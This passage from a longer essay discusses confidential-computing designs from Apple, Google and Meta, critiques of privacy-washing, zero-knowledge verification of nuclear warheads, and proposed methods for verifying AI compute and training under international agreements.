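
Google makes a similar promise about Private AI Compute but, according to noze, checks its servers against an internal list rather than a public one. This stops a rogue employee from adding an altered server but doesn't help a user who suspects Google itself.

Google DeepMind announced in September 2026, in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, that Private AI Compute can now remember things about a user across devices. A server that stores lasting memories must protect them for years, because a later break-in could expose much more than it would on a server that deletes each request.

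Meta's published design is closer to Apple's. When Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, it described an app that checks the server's software against a ledger kept by a third party. This check is stricter than Apple's, because Apple runs its own log.

In 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centers, on a system developed with Google and Nvidia. Apple's employees do not physically control those machines, which may reassure people who distrust Apple, but its users now also depend on Google and Nvidia.

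### Privacy as more than confidentiality

European data protection law gives people the right to see the data an organization holds about them, to have it erased, and to object to its use. *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (Veale, Binns and Ausloos, 2018) argues that some privacy technology makes these rights hard to honor.

One of their examples is a trial by Transport for London. In late 2016 the agency used the Wi-Fi in 54 Underground stations to record more than 500 million connection requests from passengers' phones. It scrambled each phone's identifying number, so it could no longer easily tell whose records were whose. But four places and times are enough to single out most people, so an attacker with other data might still identify passengers. The agency refused to release the records under freedom of information law for this reason. Passengers couldn't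 reduce the risk by asking for their records to be deleted, because the agency couldn't reliably find them.

Veale and colleagues don't accuse the organizations they studied of doing this on purpose. They suggest building a parallel system for handling people's requests, and telling users what they lose under each design.

This objection has little force against a server that deletes each request after answering it, since nothing is left to see or erase. It matters more for Google's new memory, where users need a way to read and delete what the service stores about them even though Google's staff can't read it. Google has to build in this access from the start.

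Deleting conversations also removes evidence. If ChatGPT had run on servers like Apple's, its users would have kept their privacy, but the newspapers suing OpenAI would have had no conversations to search. Outsiders would have had to ask the model their own questions.

Veale's later *Denied by Design* discusses encrypted systems that hide a firm's own methods. OpenMined's software is designed to allow this, since each side can black out code. That is tolerable between Google and a professional evaluator that is free to withdraw. But a bank could use the same feature to score loan applications in an enclave and then tell rejected applicants that nobody can see how it decided.

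Murphy and Shrishak (2026), a law scholar at Maynooth University and a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' Enforce unit, make a more general criticism in their March report, *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They argue that engineers reduce privacy to confidentiality because confidentiality is easy to define mathematically. A company can then meet the definition and advertise "privacy" while still predicting and influencing what people do, which they call privacy-washing. They also point out that only a few very large companies can afford to run such technology at scale, so its spread may add to those companies' power.

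Their two cases, neither of which involves enclaves, are Apple's NeuralHash and Google's Privacy Sandbox. NeuralHash was a proposal to compare photos on people's phones with fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. It met its own specification, but critics objected that a government could use the same system against political opponents. Apple paused and then dropped the plan. Part of Privacy Sandbox had the Chrome browser work out a user's interests and share them with advertisers. This reduced tracking by other companies, but the advertising still relied on observing what people read. Google retired much of the system after too few advertising companies adopted it.

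Private Cloud Compute addresses one of the critics' main complaints, that designers treat powerful companies as trustworthy, better than NeuralHash did. Apple designed it on the assumption that its own staff might try to read users' data. The complaint about power still applies, because Apple makes the phone that does the checking, writes the server software and runs the log. If Apple added a scanning function to the servers, researchers could find and publicize it, which might be enough to stop it, since public criticism stopped NeuralHash. But researchers could not block it themselves, and a user who objected could only stop using the service.

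"Privacy" is mostly the wrong word for what the enclave protected in the Gemini tests. Isaac and colleagues describe a "privacy-preserving environment", but AILuminate's prompts came from hired data providers, not from users' chats. The enclave protected Google's intellectual property and the evaluators' questions. Both deserve some protection, and Google was open about what it was protecting. Still, readers who see "privacy-preserving" in a headline may well assume it refers to their own privacy, as it will if evaluators start testing models on real conversations.

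### An enclave in the developer's own building

Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken enclave protections, so an enclave that the audited company houses protects the auditor only if the company doesn't try a similar attack. A company that succeeded could read the test questions and train its next model on them. If it extracted the signing key, it could also forge an attestation for a test it never ran.

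Compromising a single server does less damage in Apple's system than in a model test. According to 9to5Mac, Apple designed its system so that even an attacker inside one of its data centers could not target a particular person's data. The attacker would get whichever requests happened to reach the compromised server. A model test lacks this protection because the whole model and every question are on a single machine, and the host knows which machine that is.

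Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. They acknowledge that this makes leaks more likely, since breaking any one enclave exposes the model and the questions. Suppose three kinds of enclave each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. If a regulator requires matching results from all three, a forger has to break them all, and the chance of that is about 1 in 8,000. The regulator gets a more reliable result than one enclave would give, but the chance that the developer's model and the auditor's questions leak rises from 5% to about 14%.

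Another option is to put the machine in a building that neither side owns, as the 2024 rehearsal did by using Microsoft's cloud. This will be harder for the largest models, which need many linked chips. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal something about the model. Few organizations have enough suitable hardware, and most of those either develop leading models or have invested in a company that does. An auditor that wants a neutral site may have to ask a government to provide one.

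## Inspection between rival states: warheads and AI data centers

An auditor who distrusts a company's hardware can ask a government for a neutral site, but two rival governments have no higher authority to ask. Each expects the other to rig any equipment it supplies and to copy any secret its inspectors see, and neither can get a court to order the other to open its files. The case for letting an actor keep its secrets during an inspection is strongest between such rivals, because the likely alternative is no inspection. Physicists proposed a way to inspect nuclear warheads without revealing their secrets more than ten years ago, and several researchers now want something similar for AI data centers.

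### Why warheads are hard to inspect

Arms treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly relied on counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites can see. New START, the most recent, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads on them, according to *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. It did not limit the thousands of warheads that the two countries have in storage or on shorter-range weapons. If a treaty required a country to destroy stored warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each object entering the dismantling plant was a real warhead, because the country could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep its weapons.

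Radiation measurements can tell a warhead from a dummy, but they also reveal how the warhead is built. Engineers have tried to solve this with an "information barrier", a device that measures the object and shows only a green or a red light. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain why such a device is hard to trust. The warhead's owner has to be sure that it doesn't leak design information, and the inspector has to be sure that the owner, who will probably keep the device between inspections, hasn't rigged it to show green. Some devices check only a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, so the owner knows which fakes will pass.

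### Five thousand bubbles

Glaser and Goldston, both at Princeton, and Barak, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, proposed a method that never records the secret. It compares each object with a reference warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine. It uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can make it expand into a visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

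Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, give the procedure, which they developed further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014):

1. The two sides agree on a number of bubbles, such as 5,000, which is what a detector would record with nothing in front of the neutron beam.
2. The inspector announces which way the sealed containers will face and where the detectors will stand.
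3. The owner, who knows the design, works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead will produce at each position. In private, the owner preloads each detector with enough bubbles to bring the total to 5,000. It prepares two detectors for every position.
4. The inspector chooses which detector of each pair goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
5. The beam passes through both objects, and the two sides count the bubbles.

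Suppose a genuine warhead adds 3,000 bubbles at one position, so the owner preloads 2,000. The total is 5,000, with a random variation of about √5,000, or 71. At another position the warhead blocks more neutrons and adds only 1,000, so the owner preloads 4,000. The inspector sees about 5,000 in both places and can't tell where the warhead is thick or thin.

A fake that adds only 2,500 bubbles at the first position gives a total of 4,500, which is 500 too few. A shortfall that large is about seven standard deviations and would happen by chance far less than once in a billion measurements. The owner could try to hide it by preloading 2,500 bubbles, but if the inspector put that detector behind the reference warhead, it would show 5,500. If the owner prepares one honest detector and one altered one, there is a 50% chance that the inspector puts the altered one behind the fake. The chance of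 this happening in all of five rounds, with fresh detectors each time, is about 3%.

The random variation could also leak information. If the owner preloaded exactly 2,000 bubbles every time, only the 3,000 from the warhead would vary, and the spread would be about 55 instead of 71. With enough measurements, an inspector could infer the warhead's count from the spread. Glaser and colleagues therefore require the preload to vary randomly in the same way as the measurement.

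The method protects an owner's secrets only if the owner follows the rules, because a fake warhead leaves a pattern in the detector counts. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) found that an honest owner could also leak secrets by accident. Marleau and most of the exercise's panel worked at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. If a warhead stood slightly out of line, its edges would show up in the counts. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show only the preload, which is a negative of the warhead's image.

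*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) describes one remedy, a physical version of a commitment. The two sides photograph the detectors but don't develop the film. The warhead's owner then examines the detectors in private and releases them only if they reveal nothing. Afterward the inspector can compare them with the photographs to check that the owner didn't alter them.

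### A test with metal cubes

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton tried the method with real neutrons but no nuclear material. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel under a hood to represent the inside of a warhead, and placed seven preloaded detectors behind them. The target was about 1,191 bubbles per detector, totaled over ten exposures. An object identical to the reference gave counts that differed from the target only by chance.

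The team then tested four fakes. Three failed overwhelmingly, including one that differed from the reference by a single cube. For the fourth, the team replaced one steel cube with aluminum, and the result was less clear. A genuine object would look at least that suspicious about 1.3% of the time, so an inspector would want to repeat the test.

Real warheads are harder to verify because inspectors must check their isotopes as well as their shape. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) credits Philippe's experiment with the highest level of information security but notes that it is not fully sensitive to fakes made from the wrong isotopes. Fast neutrons interact in similar ways with different nuclei, so a fake with the right shape and a cheaper grade of uranium might pass. Glaser and Goldston have simulated a beam of slower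 neutrons that would help detect such fakes.

No treaty has used the method. In 2023 GAO reported that devices for measuring the radiation signatures of weapons might need another five to ten years of development. New START expired on February 5, 2026, and *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia now have no binding limits on deploying strategic weapons. To use the method in a treaty, they would first have to negotiate a new one.

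### Finding one real warhead

Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) that "you just need to know that one warhead is good," but the bubble counts can't establish this. They show only that the objects match, and Marleau and colleagues point out that the objects would also match if every container were empty.

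Glaser and colleagues suggest that the inspector pick the reference warhead at random from a base where the weapons are deployed. A country that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its own defenses, and it wouldn't know which missile the inspector would choose. Marleau and colleagues would have the inspector pick several warheads and compare them. A mixture of real warheads and dummies would fail the comparison, so a dummy could pass as the reference only if every pick was a dummy. If a country had put dummies on a tenth of its missiles, the chance of that happening with five random picks would be 1 in 100,000.

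Inspectors then have to use seals and constant surveillance to make sure nobody swaps the chosen warhead before the measurement. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls the choice of a reference an open question, because a full answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose cryptographic records for warheads. These could help with tracking, but someone still has to connect each record to a physical object.

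The mathematics therefore depends on an ordinary inspection, in which a person visits a base, points to a missile and follows the warhead. The mathematics also does not account for warheads that the owner never declared, a problem that Glaser and Goldston call very important but do not address.

### Three proposals for AI

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would run into the same distrust. Neither country would let the other's inspectors copy its companies' model weights or read its citizens' conversations. Enclaves may not be enough, because each side would have to trust the chip maker. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* doubts that rival states will trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using enclave attestation for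 this purpose still requires research and development.

Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, proposes recording a data center's network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre's team proposes proving how a developer trained its model. Speakers at the AViD workshop in May 2026 discussed measuring the chips' power draw.

| | What it would show | What would stay hidden | Readiness |
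|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic with random audits | Whether sampled work followed the agreed rules | Weights, code, conversations and anything else outside the agreed answer | Working draft |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Whether a declared training run followed a committed procedure, and claims such as how much computing it used | Training data, weights and architecture | Design only, with a proof of concept perhaps in 2029 |
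| Power sensors | Roughly what kind of work the chips were doing | Nearly everything else | Early experiments |

### Record all traffic, audit a sample

Cankaya imagines an agreement under which countries could run only approved AI systems, even inside a company, and would ban certain uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. The checks would work like this:

1. Devices called network taps receive a copy of the traffic that passes through the cables of the AI servers.
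2. The taps compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the other country. The owner stores the traffic itself.
3. Later, the other country picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must load the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers in the same building, with no connection to the outside.
4. Those computers repeat the work to confirm the record and check it against the rules. They release an answer in a format that the two countries agreed on beforehand.

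Each country supplies its own processor, and the machines check one another's results, so the countries never have to trust the same processor. Both need to trust only simple parts that contain no logic, such as the splitter that copies the light in a cable, and they can take those apart. Glaser and colleagues chose bubble detectors for much the same reason.

Random checks can be effective because a country that wants to cheat in secret must avoid being caught even once. Suppose one task in 100,000 breaks the rules and auditors check a million random tasks. If they recognize every violation they check, the chance that they find none is about 1 in 22,000.

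It may not recognize them, however. Deciding whether a conversation is part of a fraud is much harder than counting bubbles. A hardware fault could also cause a hash mismatch. If the two countries treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they excuse too many, a cheater can blame the equipment. Cankaya wants them to agree in advance on a procedure for gradually disclosing more until the cause is clear.

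Cankaya aims to install the system within weeks or months, using existing parts, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has shown that a complete system can meet these targets, and Cankaya invites engineers and security experts to find mistakes in the draft. The system also needs guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps.

A secret data center would escape inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops a related way to record traffic, describes undeclared computing as "fully outside of the scope of this work". Glaser and Goldston left the same gap for undeclared warheads, although a large data center is harder to hide than a warhead because it needs so much electricity.

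### Proving a training run

ZkAudit proves every step of training, which is practical only for small models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of steps. The developer first commits to its data, its starting weights and its training procedure. During the run it publishes hashes of its intermediate results, while network taps record the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks a step. The developer repeats that step and proves in zero knowledge that the result matches both the hashes and the recorded traffic. Without the taps, a developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.

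The same proofs could cover claims about the whole run, such as a claim that it used less than an agreed amount of computing. Unlike FlashProve, which proves which model produced an answer, the design would work with the rounded arithmetic that chips normally use and would keep the architecture secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. An earlier estimate they cite put the increase at a factor of about 500,000. But the new figure covers only the extra work during training, not the cost of making the proofs. Most of it comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result each time, which the team measured for a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips. Nobody has yet tried the complete system on a large model.

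In June 2026 the team listed thirteen open problems and expected to need about three years to build a proof of concept that others could deploy. Its first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or the reinforcement learning that developers do after the main training run. The team acknowledges that both are increasingly important for the most capable models. A treaty that relied on the first version would miss much of what countries might want to limit.

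A valid proof would also not rule out a second, undeclared run. A country could train a larger model elsewhere and still prove that the declared one stayed under the limit.

### Measuring power

Power sensors reveal much less. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary, they give a noisy and coarse picture of what a data center is doing, which can be an advantage when countries worry about leaks. Inspectors also don't have to trust data reported by the inspected country's chips. Researchers at the workshop described initial work on using the chips' power signatures to sort workloads into broad types without exposing secrets.

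Cankaya considers such coarse measurements inadequate for detecting secret AI development. The share of computing that goes into training doesn't show which model is running or what people are using it for. Sensors might be more useful for a simpler rule, such as a temporary halt to all large training runs, since almost any long period of training would then violate it. A cheater would try to make training look like ordinary use, and nobody knows yet how well that would work.

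### Would states otherwise refuse?

Disputes over inspection can limit an agreement, as they did with nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on the number of on-site inspections (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). Their 1963 treaty instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Both countries continued testing underground.

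But countries have also accepted intrusive inspections without cryptography. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles opened missile bases to inspectors from the other side, and the START I treaty of 1991 came with a 74-page inspection protocol. The New START inspections ended for political reasons, not because they revealed too much. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. In 2025 it offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year without verification, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*, and the United States let the treaty expire without a formal reply. A better detector would probably not have changed either country's decision.

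The argument for sealed inspection is more convincing when the inspectors must not see the object at all. A country can let inspectors count its missiles, but letting them study a warhead could help other countries build one. This matters most if the inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons. *Risky Business*, by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that some countries have dismantled warheads voluntarily but that there has never been a multilateral effort to verify this. A partnership of 25 countries has been practicing such verification. China has never joined an agreement to limit strategic nuclear arms, according to NTI, so even a narrow proof about its warheads would let other countries verify more than they can today.

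For AI, the argument is an untested prediction about negotiations. Cankaya expects that the rules countries are willing to discuss will depend largely on what they can verify. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues go further and argue that the verification technology has to exist before talks begin. They acknowledge a counterexample, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. Countries may also sign an AI agreement without one, but each would then have little reason to believe that the others were complying.

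Governments might also reject sealed inspection. One that refuses foreign inspectors may refuse foreign equipment attached to every cable of its best data centers, even with a promise that the equipment will reveal very little. Power sensors might be easier to accept, but they would verify less.

### Companies can't refuse in the same way

A legislature can order a company to open its records, and can fine it or bar it from selling its product if it doesn't. Monsanto, for example, had to give the government its data on pesticides in order to sell them. An AI company can insist on a sealed proof or no inspection at all only because the law lets it refuse inspection.

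Companies have some bargaining power, because a developer could keep its models out of a small country that demanded too much, and many current checks depend on voluntary cooperation. A proof may well be the best an outside evaluator can get this year. That is a reason to accept the proof for now, but it does not justify a law that treats the company's consent as permanently necessary.

The risk of theft is also a good reason to control a model's weights strictly and limit what even a legislature's inspectors can take away, since every extra copy could be stolen. But it doesn't justify barring all outsiders from examining the weights, because inspectors can do so on the company's premises without copying them. The Illinois law lets a developer require its auditor to work this way.

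An international agreement could blur this difference. Cankaya assumes that the inspecting country is working with its own companies to steal secrets, so the design protects the inspected companies from commercial rivals as well as from a foreign state. Those companies might then argue that evidence sufficient for Chinese inspectors should also be sufficient for California's regulators. California need not accept that argument, because it isn't a foreign rival and can punish an inspector who leaks. A treaty could state that its limits on foreign inspectors don't apply to a country's own regulators.

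### What citizens could learn

New START gave citizens some basic facts. In 2022, for example, Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers with 1,549 warheads, and the US State Department reported the figures to Congress. People without access to any missile base could at least compare the warhead total with the treaty's limit of 1,550.

Citizens could learn less from a warhead proof than the inspectors do. The two governments could publish the bubble counts, since counts near 5,000 reveal nothing about the design. But anyone can make up such numbers, so the test, like the coloring puzzle, convinces only the inspector who made the choices. Marleau and colleagues note that other parties may want assurance that the owner and the inspector aren't colluding to fake the results. Inspectors from several countries with conflicting interests would help, because they would all have to collude.

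Proofs of training could be more open. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer puts its hashes in a public record. Outsiders might be able to check later proofs against these hashes, but they would still have to trust whoever installed the network taps. In Cankaya's design, the hashes go to the other country, and citizens would learn only what the two governments decided to announce.

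The governments may decide to announce very little. Mayhew and colleagues advise countries to raise suspected violations early and, where possible, in confidence, because public accusations make each side less willing to change its position. They draw this lesson from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating. The advice is sensible for saving a treaty, but it means citizens may be the last to hear that their own government has broken one. The governments could agree to publish any unresolved dispute by a set date and to release yearly totals of audits and failures.

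Inspection would also extend to citizens, because Cankaya's taps would cover users' conversations with AI systems. The data center's owner would have to store these conversations for possible audits. They wouldn't leave the building, but software inside it would check a random sample for banned uses. An international agreement might require the company to keep chats that users had deleted, as a court order once required OpenAI to do. Such a treaty would need to limit how long the records are stored and ban anyone, including the country's own police, from using them for anything other than audits.

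### Weapons, weights and profits

A warhead design is the clearest example of information that would be dangerous if released, one of the four kinds of secret that a compliance proof can hide. Keeping the design secret protects people in every country, including those who want their governments to have no such weapons. Citizens need to know how many warheads exist and whether their government is really destroying them, but they can judge both without seeing the design.

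Model weights are a less clear case because both the public and the company have an interest in protecting them. Criminals or a hostile state could steal the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks and remove its safeguards. The weights are also the company's most valuable product. The security argument doesn't apply when a developer lets anyone download the weights, as Meta does with Llama 4 Maverick, and it is weak for a model that can't do much harm.

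The case for secrecy is different for much of the information surrounding the weights. A method that makes training cheaper is worth money to its owner, and a government may want to keep it from a rival country. A list of the books in the training data, or a record of the safety tests that a model failed, would rarely help anyone build a weapon. If a developer seals all of these together, information that is merely embarrassing gets the same protection as the most dangerous material.

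Regulators could avoid this by asking, for each item, who would be harmed if it became public and whether a few trusted people could examine it safely. Publishing a warhead design would harm the public, and even foreign inspectors shouldn't see it. Some of the harm from publishing model weights would fall on the public, but a domestic inspector could examine them under guard. Publishing a failed safety test would usually harm the company, and the public would have good reason to want the result.
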